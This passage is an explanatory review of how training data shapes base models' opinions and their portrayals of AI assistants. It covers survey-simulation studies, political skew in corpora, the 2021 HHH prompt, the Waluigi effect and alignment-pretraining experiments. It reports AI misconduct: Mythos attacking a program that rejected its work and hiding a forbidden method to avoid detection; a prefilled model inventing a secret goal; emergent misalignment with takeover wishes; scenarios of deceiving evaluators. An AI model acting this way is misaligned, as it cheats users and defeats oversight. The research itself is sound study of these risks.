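The base models came closer to the survey than their post-trained versions in every comparison, but they barely beat the uniform guess on total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. The base models averaged between 25% and 27%, the post-trained models between 37% and 46%, and the uniform guess 27%. The base models beat the guess in only 11 of 21 comparisons on this measure, but in 20 of 21 on Wasserstein distance, which counts an error as smaller when the answer is closer on the scale. So the base models roughly matched where opinion lies on the scale, but not the exact proportion of people giving each answer.

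Groups that were far apart in the survey also tended to be far apart in the base models' answers, though the differences were only about 70% as large. The post-trained models exaggerated the differences to about twice their size in the survey.

When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked the models to state the percentages directly, the post-trained versions were usually more accurate than the base models. Claude Opus 4.6, which they tested only this way, did best, with an average total variation distance of 14%. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found a similar difference between sampling and describing in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. When they repeatedly gave an instruction-tuned model the same persona and question, it returned the same answer every time on more than half of the items. Asking the model to describe the distribution instead cut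 the error by more than half. A researcher who only wants to know what share of the public holds a view may therefore get a more accurate answer by asking a post-trained model for an estimate than by sampling answers from a base model.

*SimBench* (2025) reports that base models are generally more accurate on questions that divide people, while instruction-tuned models are more accurate where most people agree. Giving more varied answers would be enough to produce this pattern, so it is only partial evidence that base models know more about contested issues. Grief-Albert and colleagues used survey answers from 2019, but the models' corpora run to 2024 or 2025, so some of the mismatch may come from changes in public opinion.

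### Political content in training corpora

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues looked for political skew in training data. They drew random samples of English documents from the pretraining corpora of three open model families, OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, excluding the code and mathematics portions. Each sample contained about 175,000 to 474,000 documents. Two language models then classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

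About 95% of the pretraining documents were neutral, mostly because they weren't about politics. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus, by 1.77 to 1 in OLMo 3's main corpus, 2.27 to 1 in Falcon2's and 2.55 to 1 in Pythia's. The true ratios may be higher, because in a check against human labels, the classifier recognized 59% of left-leaning news articles and 75% of right-leaning ones.

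To compare data with models, Ceron and colleagues measured the stance of each on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. For a corpus, the stance on an issue is

(S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O is the number that oppose it. Three supporting documents for every opposing one give a stance of 0.5. For the models they used a similar scale from −1 to 1, based on 239 statements from European voting-advice applications, which match voters with parties. They put each statement in 72 versions and sampled 30 answers to every version.

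The stances of the OLMo 3 base model had a correlation of 0.92 with those of its main pretraining corpus. The correlation was 0.88 for Falcon2 and 0.66 for Pythia. The Pythia result was not statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to the model's many invalid answers. The average over all pairs of models and datasets, including post-trained versions of OLMo 3, was 0.88.

These are strong correlations, but each is based on only eight issues, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.92 runs from 0.62 to 0.99. Ceron and colleagues say that their results don't establish cause and effect. The corpora are also so alike, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their stances, that a model would probably correlate well even with a corpus it had never trained on. Correlation also ignores scale, so a model that took every position twice as strongly as its corpus would still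 have a correlation of 1 with it, but would fail a test of corpus fidelity.

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) compared models with both a corpus and the public, using a survey on 32 US Supreme Court cases with at least 1,500 respondents per case. In a case about COVID limits on religious gatherings, for example, 53.6% of respondents agreed with the Court, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats. Xu and colleagues used keywords to find documents about each case and had a language model rate how far each document supported the Court's decision.

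Two versions of OLMo, an earlier model in the same series, had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with their pretraining corpus, and neither had a significant correlation with the survey respondents. A further test confirmed that both were significantly closer to the corpus than to the public. The results for other models were less clear. For example, Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with an approximation of its corpus and 0.48 with Democratic respondents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All the models in this study had gone through post-training, so the results are only indirect evidence about base models.

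Santurkar and colleagues found that base models were closest to moderates, whereas the corpora lean left. The studies used different models and questions, but both results could hold even for a single model. If a model's answers lean slightly left on most issues and are otherwise mixed, they will be closer to moderates' answers than to committed liberals'. Ceron and colleagues' finding that base models had weaker stances than post-trained ones fits this explanation.

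### Quality filters as a choice of authors

Much of the text that developers collect from the web is boilerplate, stray code, pornography or hate speech, so they use programs called quality filters to decide which pages to train on. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3 from its published description. Their version is a classifier that distinguishes reference texts from random web pages. The reference texts were books, Wikipedia and web pages linked to in popular Reddit posts. A page gets a high score if its words and phrases resemble those in the reference texts.

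The choice of reference texts affects which other writers get into the corpus. Wikipedia's editors have a persistent gender imbalance, and relatively few of them come from rural areas. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and 43% identified as liberal, while 19% identified as conservative. In an open copy of the collection of web pages linked from Reddit, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and British and American news outlets were the most common sources.

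Gururangan and colleagues tested whose writing the filter scores highest by applying it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. These are all amateur articles from the same kind of publication, so differences in score are more likely to reflect subject, style and background than genre. Newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to get higher scores.

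The scores also depended on subject, length and style. In a sample of 10,000 opinion articles, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored on average 35 percentage points higher than those about food, after adjusting for other features. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. The scores did not match other measures of quality, such as the factual reliability of news sources or literary prizes.

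The schools were not a random sample. They all used the same website template, and teachers probably shaped some of the articles. The wealth of a school's area is only a rough guide to any one pupil's background. *AboutMe* (2024) studies the effects of English-language filters using people's descriptions of themselves on web pages, which are more direct evidence of authorship.

Filters of this kind probably don't explain most of the political skew. Ceron and colleagues describe the corpora of Falcon2 and Pythia as the least curated of those they studied, yet both had a higher ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents than OLMo 3's corpus. That suggests much of the imbalance was already in the text available for collection. But filtering can change whose writing represents each side. If it removes many informal posts by rural conservatives and keeps newspaper columns by urban ones,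 the corpus will still contain conservative arguments, but in a different voice and perhaps with different priorities.

### Is a base model at least the fairer sample?

Defenders of base models can reply that post-training often makes the skew worse. Ceron and colleagues found 6.28 and 4.46 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in two post-training datasets for OLMo 3. These ratios were much higher than in any pretraining corpus, although a smaller share of the post-training text was political. Jang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models sampled survey answers less accurately than their base models in every model family they could compare, and that the gap grew with each stage of post-training.

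This is a good reason to choose a base model for generating a varied set of simulated respondents. But post-training doesn't necessarily have the same political effect on every model. In the study by Santurkar and colleagues, AI21's post-trained model matched much the same groups as the base models, while OpenAI's did not. Even when a base model is closer to the public than a post-trained model is, it can still differ too much from the public to be representative.

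Pollsters weight unrepresentative samples, and researchers can do something similar with a base model. Suppose people under 30 wrote 80% of the text about a proposed law, and 60% of them support it. Older people wrote the other 20%, and 30% of them support it. A model that matches this corpus will produce a supporter 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54% of the time. If people under 30 are a fifth of the adult population, the true figure is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%. A researcher could prompt for each age group separately and combine the answers using census shares, which replaces the corpus's weights on the personas in the mixture formula with the population's.

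The correction works only if the model portrays each group accurately. If it shrank the gap between the two groups to 70% of its real size by moving older people's answers towards younger people's, it would put older people's support at 39%, and the weighted estimate would be 43%, still 7 points too high. Weighting also can't recover the views of people who write little or nothing online, because the model's older persona is based on older people who do write online. Kang and colleagues add that a few demographic traits leave most of a person's character unspecified, and recommend giving the model a sample of a real person's dialogue or a long life story instead.

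A model whose answers matched the public's exactly would be representative, but it would also reproduce the public's prejudices. For this reason, Santurkar and colleagues say developers should not treat a closer match with public opinion as a goal in itself. Ceron and colleagues decline to recommend an equal balance of political views in the corpus, because giving every opinion the same opportunity could mean including defences of Nazism. They ask developers to document what their corpora contain.

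## The 2021 prompt that asked a base model to play an AI assistant

Simulated survey respondents portray people, and a training corpus contains plenty of text by people. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic had base models play a general-purpose AI assistant, a role with far less text in the corpus. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021), they began without any further training, by placing a long prompt before each user's message and having the model continue the text.

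### Fourteen invented conversations

The prompt was 4,600 words long and consisted mostly of fourteen fictional conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Two members of the team wrote it ad hoc, before they had any tests to tune it for. The full text is online in jareddk's *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. A short opening paragraph introduces the conversations and lists the assistant's traits, such as being polite, honest and "humble-but-knowledgeable". One user wonders whether to salt the water for spaghetti, another needs Python code to flatten nested dictionaries, and a third has had tingling in the left hand for three weeks. The assistant asks what exactly the person needs and admits when it is unsure. When a user asks about the Bangladeshi election of June 1996, it first recommends Wikipedia, then offers what it remembers and asks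 the user to double-check.

To get a reply to a new message, a program adds the message after the last conversation, followed by the label that introduces the assistant's turns. The model then predicts the next tokens as it would for any other text. When the model produces the label for the human's turn, the program stops it and shows the user the text it generated before that label.

The prompt gives the model evidence about what kind of document it is continuing. On its own, a question about a tingling hand could come from a medical forum, a novel or an advertisement. The opening paragraph makes a collection of AI dialogues much more probable, and the list of traits makes patient, careful speakers more likely than rude ones. Each conversation then narrows the range of likely characters further, as the cues did in the toy corpus. A sarcastic character is unlikely to have written considerate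 replies in all fourteen conversations, so by the end it has almost no probability. The model's answer to the new question is roughly what the remaining characters would write next.

Askell and colleagues contrast prompting with fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the same text. If the prompt is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63, a model gives 64 a very high probability as the next number. A model fine-tuned on that list won't give 64 a high probability at the start of a new text, though it will predict the later numbers once the sequence continues. Fine-tuning changes the model's predictions about text in general, whereas a prompt only gives it a particular context to continue.

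They also found a way to do without the prompt, which they called context distillation. They trained a copy of the model to give the same probabilities without the prompt as the original gave with it, using the loss

L(θ) = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X)),

where p₀ is the original model, C is the prompt, p_θ is the copy and X is text from a large corpus. This was an early kind of post-training, and it had no outside source of information about the character. Whatever the copy learned about the Assistant came from the base model's predictions about who would speak as in the fourteen conversations.

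### What the model added to the prompt

Askell and colleagues tested models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They wrote about 200 questions on helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other matters, each with a better and a worse answer, and checked which answer each model ranked higher. The prompt raised scores, and larger models scored higher with it.

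The results on harm are the most informative, because no conversation in the prompt shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation. The prompted models still did better on the harm questions, and in use they often avoided harmful behaviour. They presumably drew the refusals from what polite and honest characters do in the training corpus.

The prompt had a similar effect on toxic language. The researchers took 1,000 openings from a public collection, half of them labelled toxic, and scored the models' continuations with an automatic detector. Without the prompt, larger models produced more toxic text. The prompt reduced the amount, and after toxic openings the reduction grew with model size. Such detectors have known faults, including biased labels for text about certain minorities, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

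Even so, the models fabricated information in conversation, although they did best on the honesty questions. Askell and colleagues found this "a bit ironic". The researchers also doubted that a prompt could make a model honest about itself, because it might only imitate the honest-seeming people in its training data. It might imply, for example, that it could book a flight. That would be true of a travel agent but not of a language model with no access to a booking system, and the 2021 corpus had little text from which a model could learn the difference.

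### The argument of "the void"

In *the void*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025) built a wider argument on this gap, which Jan summarises in *Jan's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. A base model learns to predict speakers from text that such speakers wrote. The first prompts asked it to predict a helpful AI assistant when none existed, so the corpus had no data on one. System messages (a developer's standing instructions) and post-training constrained the character only lightly. The rest of the character developed as text about chatbots entered later corpora and taught each new model what an AI assistant is like. Some of that text is safety research predicting that AI will turn against people, so the researchers may be encouraging the behaviour they fear.

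The claim that there was no data is too strong. By 2021 people had written a great deal about Siri and Alexa, and players of AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-2, had written scenes with a friendly, helpful AI. There were also thousands of fictional AIs and millions of posts by human helpers. The corpus had no record of a real system that could both debug code and discuss a poem by Emily Brontë, but a model could assemble such a character from these sources.

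The prompt constrains some of the character's traits more than others. It includes a lot of detail about the assistant's manners but almost none about its nature. Nobody in the fourteen conversations asks the assistant who made it, what it wants or whether it minds being switched off. Some of its lines, such as the remark that its memory is "a bit hazy", would suit a human volunteer better than a machine. A kind person, a benevolent AI and a hostile AI biding its time could all have written these conversations. The text is about equally probable under all three, so the prompt does little to change their relative odds, which stay close to those the corpus suggests for a character described as an AI assistant.

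Later chatbots provide some evidence about where the missing details come from. Marks and colleagues collected cases in which an assistant described itself as human. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained sugar cravings by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending business, told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 reported running code on its own MacBook Pro. Developers probably did not train for any of this, and the obvious source is the human speakers in the corpus.

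Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, including words about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, the standard example of a disastrous aim in writing about AI takeover. Because the researchers supplied the idea of a secret goal, the result isn't evidence that Claude has one. It does show that, even after extensive post-training, the model filled in the missing goal with that of a stock character from stories about AI.

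In the discussion under *the void* (2025), its author wrote more generally that most or all of the notable traits of today's assistants were either early choices by people, perhaps thoughtless ones, or details that the models filled in because nobody had specified them. That seems right for the blazer and the paperclips. It is harder to establish for a general disposition such as caution or ambition, which could come from fiction, human behaviour or later training, and can't be traced to its source by a single phrase.

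### AI transcripts in later corpora

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the web soon contained huge numbers of its replies, along with reviews, complaints and news stories about it. A base model trained on that text can imitate the habits of an actual chatbot, so it relies less on science fiction or helpful strangers as models for an AI assistant.

Sometimes a model copies too much from its training data. In December 2023 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, refused a request because it would break OpenAI's policy. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's output, some of which had got into Grok's training data. If most transcripts in which an AI names its maker name OpenAI, a model that matches its corpus should usually name OpenAI too, and any other company has to train it not to.

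The essay's argument depends not only on models copying transcripts but also on descriptions of an AI affecting how a model portrays one. Marks and colleagues describe two experiments that support this. In the first, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, even though its training included no examples of Pangolin speaking German. In the second, Hua and colleagues trained a model on documents stating that it added type hints (labels for the kinds of data a program uses) to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that someone was evaluating it.

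Both experiments used text that was heavily concentrated on one named system. In a real corpus, statements about AI are scattered, contradictory and mixed with trillions of other tokens, so the effect could be much weaker. A better test would compare models pretrained on corpora that portray AI differently.

Chatbot text in the training data also complicates the idea of a base model. Even if a developer gives a model no training in how to behave, the corpus now includes output from other companies' models that had such training. If a recent base model apologises and adds warnings when it portrays an AI, it may have learned some of those manners from web text produced by OpenAI's post-trained models. A recent base model should therefore need a much shorter prompt than the one Askell and colleagues used. In 2021, human raters preferred models prompted with all fourteen conversations to models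 prompted with only one.

### How much can post-training override?

Jan objects that the essay underestimates post-training, which is no longer brief compared with pretraining. Jan thinks that with enough reinforcement learning, a model develops new internal machinery instead of just giving more weight to some of what it already had. Jan adds that LessWrong posts about AI risk are a tiny fraction of what the internet says about AI.

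On the first point, nostalgebraist replied that training still seems to act on whole characters. His main example was emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues found when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code in response to simple programming tasks. The models then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. Training that changed only one habit shouldn't have had this effect, but it could result from a change in the kind of character the model portrays. The example supports his view of how training generalises, but it doesn't show what much longer reinforcement learning does.

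A model's prediction depends on the text that resembles the current context, so the second objection is based on the wrong total. The relevant figure is the proportion of AI characters in similar situations that are hostile, however small a part of the corpus all AI characters make up. Safety research may be a small part even of the text about such characters. Novels, films and newspaper articles about dangerous AI reach far more people, and writers copy them. Nostalgebraist denied that he wanted people to stop discussing the risks. He asked for equally specific writing about the AI that people would like to have.

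Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed with most of the essay but not with its worry about such discussions. He imagined a model with only two personas, one good and one bad. He suggested that more text about misaligned AI might shift their relative weights by a couple of bits, while post-training has an effect many orders of magnitude larger. Two bits multiply the odds by four, so a bad persona that began at one to nine would move to four to nine. If post-training then favoured the good persona by a factor of a million, that shift would be too small to notice.

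That reasoning holds when the two personas behave differently during post-training. A rude assistant and a polite one answer ordinary questions differently, so training can easily separate them. But an assistant that is always good and one that is good only while its developers are watching may give the same answers in every training conversation. If they do, training on those conversations doesn't change the odds between them, and a two-bit shift from the corpus remains in full. Developers can reduce the problem by training on situations where the two would act differently, as long as they think of the right situations and the model can't tell they are tests.

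### The Waluigi effect

In a 2023 LessWrong post, Cleo Nardo argued that describing a good character may call up a bad one. Nardo named this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's Mario games. Fiction is full of helpful characters who turn out to be traitors, and when a story insists on a character's virtues, the plot often contradicts them. So when a prompt describes a loyal, honest assistant, the model assigns some probability to an impostor. An impostor can behave well for as long as the story requires, but a sincere assistant would never betray anyone. After a betrayal, good behaviour is no longer evidence of sincerity, because an impostor would fake that too.

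Suppose that after the description there is a 10% chance that the character is an impostor, and that an impostor reveals itself with probability 5% at each reply. The chance that this happens in the first reply is 0.5%. Each good reply is slight evidence that the character is sincere, so after fifty of them the chance that it is an impostor has fallen to about 0.8%. However long the conversation lasts, the total chance that an impostor reveals itself can't exceed the original 10%.

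The popular version of the argument, that any conversation ends in betrayal if it goes on long enough, also depends on the risk per reply staying constant instead of declining. This could happen, for example, if early replies drop out of the context or the model gives good behaviour too little weight. At a constant 0.5% per reply, the chance of a betrayal is 22% after fifty replies and 92% after five hundred. Real models do drift in long texts, so a constant risk is possible, but it would be a prediction error rather than a consequence of matching the corpus.

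The betrayal is also less permanent than the argument implies. Stories contain reformed villains, and a shocking remark may turn out to be a joke or a line in a play. Marks and colleagues describe a related training result, called inoculation prompting. When researchers changed the insecure-code examples so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, the model no longer became broadly misaligned, because essentially the same code was no longer evidence of bad character.

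Emergent misalignment partly fits the Waluigi effect, since a small amount of bad behaviour changed much of the Assistant's character. But it can be explained without the idea of an opposite character. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model infers malice because people who slip security holes into code are more likely than others to be malicious. The paperclip reply fits the effect better, because the model went on to hide its invented goal behind an ordinary, helpful answer, although the researchers had written the beginning of the betrayal.

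The 2021 experiment counts against a strong version of the effect. If a list of virtues mainly led models to play impostors, Askell and colleagues' prompt should have made the models worse, but it made them less toxic and better on the questions about harm. Most of those measurements used single replies, so they provide little evidence about betrayals late in a conversation. Researchers could test for these by running long dialogues with a base model, with and without the list of virtues, and counting how often the character turns bad without provocation.

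### The case for a benign prior

Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Alignment By Default* takes a more hopeful view of the corpus. Human writing is full of judgements about conduct. A promise commits the speaker, an accusation calls for an answer, and an excuse implies that there was a standard to meet. A model can't predict such text well without learning how these things relate. The essay concludes that pretraining gives a model a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do and what counts as reasonable, and that post-training selects from it. On this view, pretraining does most of the work of specifying human values, which an early worry about AI held that developers would have to do from scratch.

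Askell and colleagues' results on harm are good evidence for this. The assistant in their prompt was polite, and the models playing it also showed restraint, which would be surprising if politeness and harmlessness were unrelated in the corpus.

The essay's own evidence is less direct. It cites a March 2026 study in which base models predicted human decisions in repeated strategic games better than post-trained models did, by a ratio of nearly ten to one, although the post-trained models did better in one-shot games. This suggests that base models have learned how people cooperate and retaliate over time, but it doesn't show that they favour cooperation. The essay also cites a 2024 study in which fine-tuned models tended to revert towards their pretrained behaviour, which is reassuring only if that behaviour was good.

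The essay anticipates the complaint that its thesis is unfalsifiable and names two observations that would refute the thesis. One is that a base model's tendency towards human behaviour doesn't vary with the framing of the prompt, and the other is that post-training aligns an agent trained without human data as easily as it aligns a language model. Either would show that pretraining contributes little. But neither test would distinguish a benign prior from a hostile one, since a model trained entirely on stories about treacherous machines would also respond to framing and would have learned from human data.

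The two essays agree on the central point. The Cosmos Institute essay accepts that the prior depends on the make-up of the corpus, that a base model is easy to steer towards unsafe output, and that models "inherit all of us", including our worst habits. In testing, Anthropic's model Mythos attacked a program that had rejected its work, and in rare cases it reached an answer by a forbidden method and then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. The essay sees this misconduct as an example of those inherited habits and compares it to people cutting corners under pressure. The comparison is plausible, but an assistant that cheats as often as people under pressure do is still a problem for its users.

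They disagree about which part of the corpus a model uses when it portrays an AI. Most text about conduct concerns people, and most people in it keep their promises and would not poison a reservoir. Text about powerful AI is a much smaller body of writing, and much of its drama depends on the machine going wrong. A corpus can therefore favour both decent humans and dangerous AIs, and a model can draw on either when it plays a character labelled "AI assistant". The 2021 prompt produced the decent helper, while the unfinished sentence about a secret goal produced the paperclip maker. Neither result shows how the balance would change if the corpus contained more of one kind of AI and less of the other. Researchers can find that out only by changing the corpus and training again.

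## Four training corpora that differ in what they say about AI

Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, used the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) for the worry that writing about dangerous AI could make AI more dangerous. A misaligned AI acts against the intentions of the people it works for. *the void* raises the same worry. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner as saying that the idea is still "pretty hypothetical".

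In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis by pretraining models from scratch on corpora with different text about AI. They object to the common assumption that pretraining yields a "relatively neutral substrate" that acquires values and habits only in later training. They use "alignment prior" for the distribution of good and bad conduct that a base model draws on when it portrays a given persona. An alignment prior is a persona prior described by what the personas do.

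### Building the corpora

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text. It then went through midtraining, the last stage of pretraining, on 50 billion tokens of longer and more selectively chosen text. That stage included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions so the models would recognise the format of the tests. Training one model cost about $35,000.

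The unfiltered corpus was the web text as collected. For the filtered corpus, the researchers removed most text about AI. They dropped any document that contained at least one of 221 terms, including "Skynet", "OpenAI" and "transformer", or that mentioned an intelligent machine or similar entity alongside a negative word such as "kills" or "dangerous". These rules flagged 9.30% of the pretraining documents and 7.88% of the midtraining documents. The researchers replaced them by repeating randomly chosen documents from the rest.

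They set the filter to catch too much rather than too little. One flagged document is a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a networking course, and another reports on a public meeting about military AI at Carnegie Mellon University. The filtered corpus therefore lost a lot of neutral writing about AI along with the depictions of hostile robots.

The other two corpora contained all the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents written by other language models. These documents described AIs that chose a misaligned action in one corpus and an aligned action in the other. Adding documents of one kind to increase their share of a corpus is called upsampling. The synthetic documents took the form of research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. Each explained why the AI chose its action and rejected the alternative.

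### The test questions

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 short scenarios, each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor. It can give the successor the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own values while deceiving the evaluators about this. The scenario is based on a passage in *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of how AI might develop.

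Claude based 2,671 of the questions on *AI 2027* and on blog posts, essays and podcast transcripts about AI risk. The synthetic documents retell the same scenarios, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. For the successor scenario, they include two textbook chapters with nearly the same plot, except that the AI passes on the developers' goals in one and secretly passes on its own in the other. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook on AI safety and have no synthetic documents. These held-out questions test whether an effect extends beyond the scenarios in the added text.

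In each prompt, the researchers told the base model that it was an artificial intelligence, described the scenario and the two options, and stopped where the answer letter would come next. They used four layouts and put the options in both orders, which made eight versions of every question.

As a check, they gave the questions to GPT-5.2. It chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A strong model can therefore tell which option is meant to be misaligned. A few of the labels are debatable, though. In one question, the option labelled misaligned is for the AI to obey an instruction to keep its system prompt secret.

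### Results for the base models

The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Corpus | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

All four models were trained on the same objective, but they portrayed an AI very differently. A model with no preference between personas could produce any of these results.

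The documents about aligned AIs had by far the largest effect. The effect was almost as large in percentage points on the held-out questions, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. But the two sets of questions are similar. Claude wrote both, and in the published examples the aligned option is usually to report something, ask for review or hold back, often with a clause that begins "even though" and admits a drawback. A model could do well on both sets by learning that AIs in this kind of text refer matters to their overseers. The results don't show whether it would do the same in a real task.

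The documents about misaligned AIs had a much smaller effect. They raised the rate by six percentage points on the matching questions and left it unchanged on the held-out ones.

Filtering lowered the rate on both sets, which is evidence that ordinary web text about AI makes a model's AI characters behave worse. The comparison can't show which text is responsible, because the filter removed news reports and technical articles as well as stories about killer robots. The rate may have fallen because a model trained on little text about AI relies on what it has learned about people, who mostly behave decently in such situations.

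### What a score of 45% means

The 45% may partly reflect guessing, so it can't be read as the share of AIs in the corpus that rebel. With two options, a model that guesses at random scores 50%. So does a model that always picks the first option, because each question appears in both orders. A model that guesses on four-fifths of the questions and chooses the misaligned action on only a quarter of the rest would score 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 25% = 45%.

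Guessing may account for some of the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models. Tice and colleagues found that the unfiltered model was the most likely to choose an option because of its position, which pulls a score towards 50%. The model trained with added text about misaligned AIs scored 51%, which is also about what random choice would give. It may have learned to predict worse conduct from an AI, or its choices may just have become less certain.

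The prompt's format matters too, because it looks like an exam, and in the multiple-choice text from midtraining, the letter after a question is usually the correct answer. The model may therefore be predicting which action an examiner would mark as right, rather than what an AI would do in a story or a real deployment. This means that even a corpus full of rebellious AIs could produce a low score.

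The 9.30% of flagged documents isn't the share of rebellious AIs either, since many of those documents contain no misbehaving AI at all.

### Adding the documents late in training

Tice and colleagues also trained models that saw the synthetic documents only near the end of training. Some saw them only in midtraining, where they made up about 1% of the text. Others saw them only in an extra stage after midtraining, which used a billion tokens, half synthetic and half repeated from midtraining. Both versions used about 500 million synthetic tokens, roughly a tenth of the amount in the main experiment.

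The late documents had larger effects on the base models. When documents about misaligned AIs were added in midtraining, the models made misaligned choices on 67% of the matching questions and 60% of the held-out ones. When they were added in the extra stage after midtraining, the rates were 74% and 68%. With documents about aligned AIs in the extra stage, both rates fell to about 1%.

These are the only results in the study in which a model chose the misaligned action clearly more often than chance. They are better evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment than the increase from 45% to 51%, and they hold on questions with no matching documents. However, a developer would have to concentrate such text at the end of training to reproduce them, whereas science fiction and safety essays are scattered through a normal corpus.

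They also show a limit to the arithmetic of the toy corpus, where the order of the stories made no difference. Real training makes a limited number of small corrections, so recent text can count for more. The synthetic documents were half of the text the model trained on in the extra stage, but less than 0.1% of all the text it had trained on.

The model that saw misaligned AIs throughout its training chose the misaligned action 51% of the time, compared with 67% for the model that saw them only in midtraining. Both had the same midtraining mixture, but the first had also trained on another five billion tokens of misaligned documents before that, so even extra weight for recent text doesn't explain its lower rate. The first model's rate dropped sharply in the first part of midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents hadn't changed. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation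 for this.

Chance differences between training runs may be part of the explanation. The researchers trained only one model on each corpus because more runs would have cost too much. Their margins of error, usually one or two percentage points, cover variation across the eight versions of the prompt but not the variation that would appear if they trained the same model again. The large effects of the aligned documents recur in several separately trained models, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller gaps are less certain.

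### What remains after post-training

The researchers then gave every model the same post-training, based on the public recipe for OLMo 3. This training used about 2.15 million example conversations, followed by about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the rates on the held-out questions, with no added instruction telling the model what kind of assistant to be.

| Corpus | Base model | After post-training |
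|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 40% | 29% |
| Filtered | 22% | 25% |
| Misaligned AIs throughout | 40% | 19% |
| Misaligned AIs in midtraining only | 60% | 38% |
| Misaligned AIs after midtraining | 68% | 39% |
| Aligned AIs throughout | 6% | 10% |
| Aligned AIs in midtraining only | 4% | 22% |
| Aligned AIs after midtraining | 1% | 13% |

Post-training narrowed the differences between the models but did not eliminate them. The model with aligned AIs throughout now had the lowest rate in the table, although both models with late aligned documents had lower rates than it did before post-training. The two with late misaligned documents still had the highest rates. On the matching questions, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with aligned AIs throughout chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

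Post-training made the models trained on aligned documents worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in the safety examples, which mostly teach a model to refuse toxic or dangerous requests from users and rarely deal with an AI that deceives its developers or seeks power.

The model with misaligned AIs throughout its corpus ended up better than the unfiltered one, contrary to the hypothesis. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to target in post-training, as earlier research on toxic text found. If so, a corpus with more villains could lead to a better assistant. But models given the same kind of document late in training ended up worse than the unfiltered one, so the explanation would have to depend on timing.

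Evan Hubinger argues that text about misaligned AI might shift the odds by a couple of bits, while post-training has a far larger effect. On the matching questions, the change from 45% to 74% multiplies the odds of a misaligned choice by 3.4, or 1.8 bits, and the change from 45% to 9% divides them by eight, or three bits. Post-training lowered the unfiltered model's rate from 45% to 35%, a change of only 0.6 bits. Hubinger's estimate for the corpus looks about right, but post-training had a much smaller effect in this experiment than he assumed. The comparison is limited because choice rates on a test aren't the same as the weights of two personas, and because commercial post-training is longer and aimed more directly at these behaviours.

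Other models of about the same size can also score well without the aligned documents. OLMo 3 7B, which had a longer version of the same post-training, chose the misaligned action on 11% of the held-out questions, close to the 10% for the model trained on documents about aligned AIs throughout. OLMo 3 7B was also more capable, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training.

The researchers also varied the instruction that came before the question. Telling the post-trained unfiltered model "You are an AI assistant" raised its rate on the held-out questions from 29% to 39%, but the same sentence raised the filtered model's rate only from 25% to 26%. We would expect this difference if the web text had linked the label "AI" with bad conduct. But the evidence is mixed, since the sentence made no difference to the model with misaligned AIs throughout, and it lowered the rate of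 Llama 2, an older model from Meta, from 43% to 26%.

### How well the effect withstands further training

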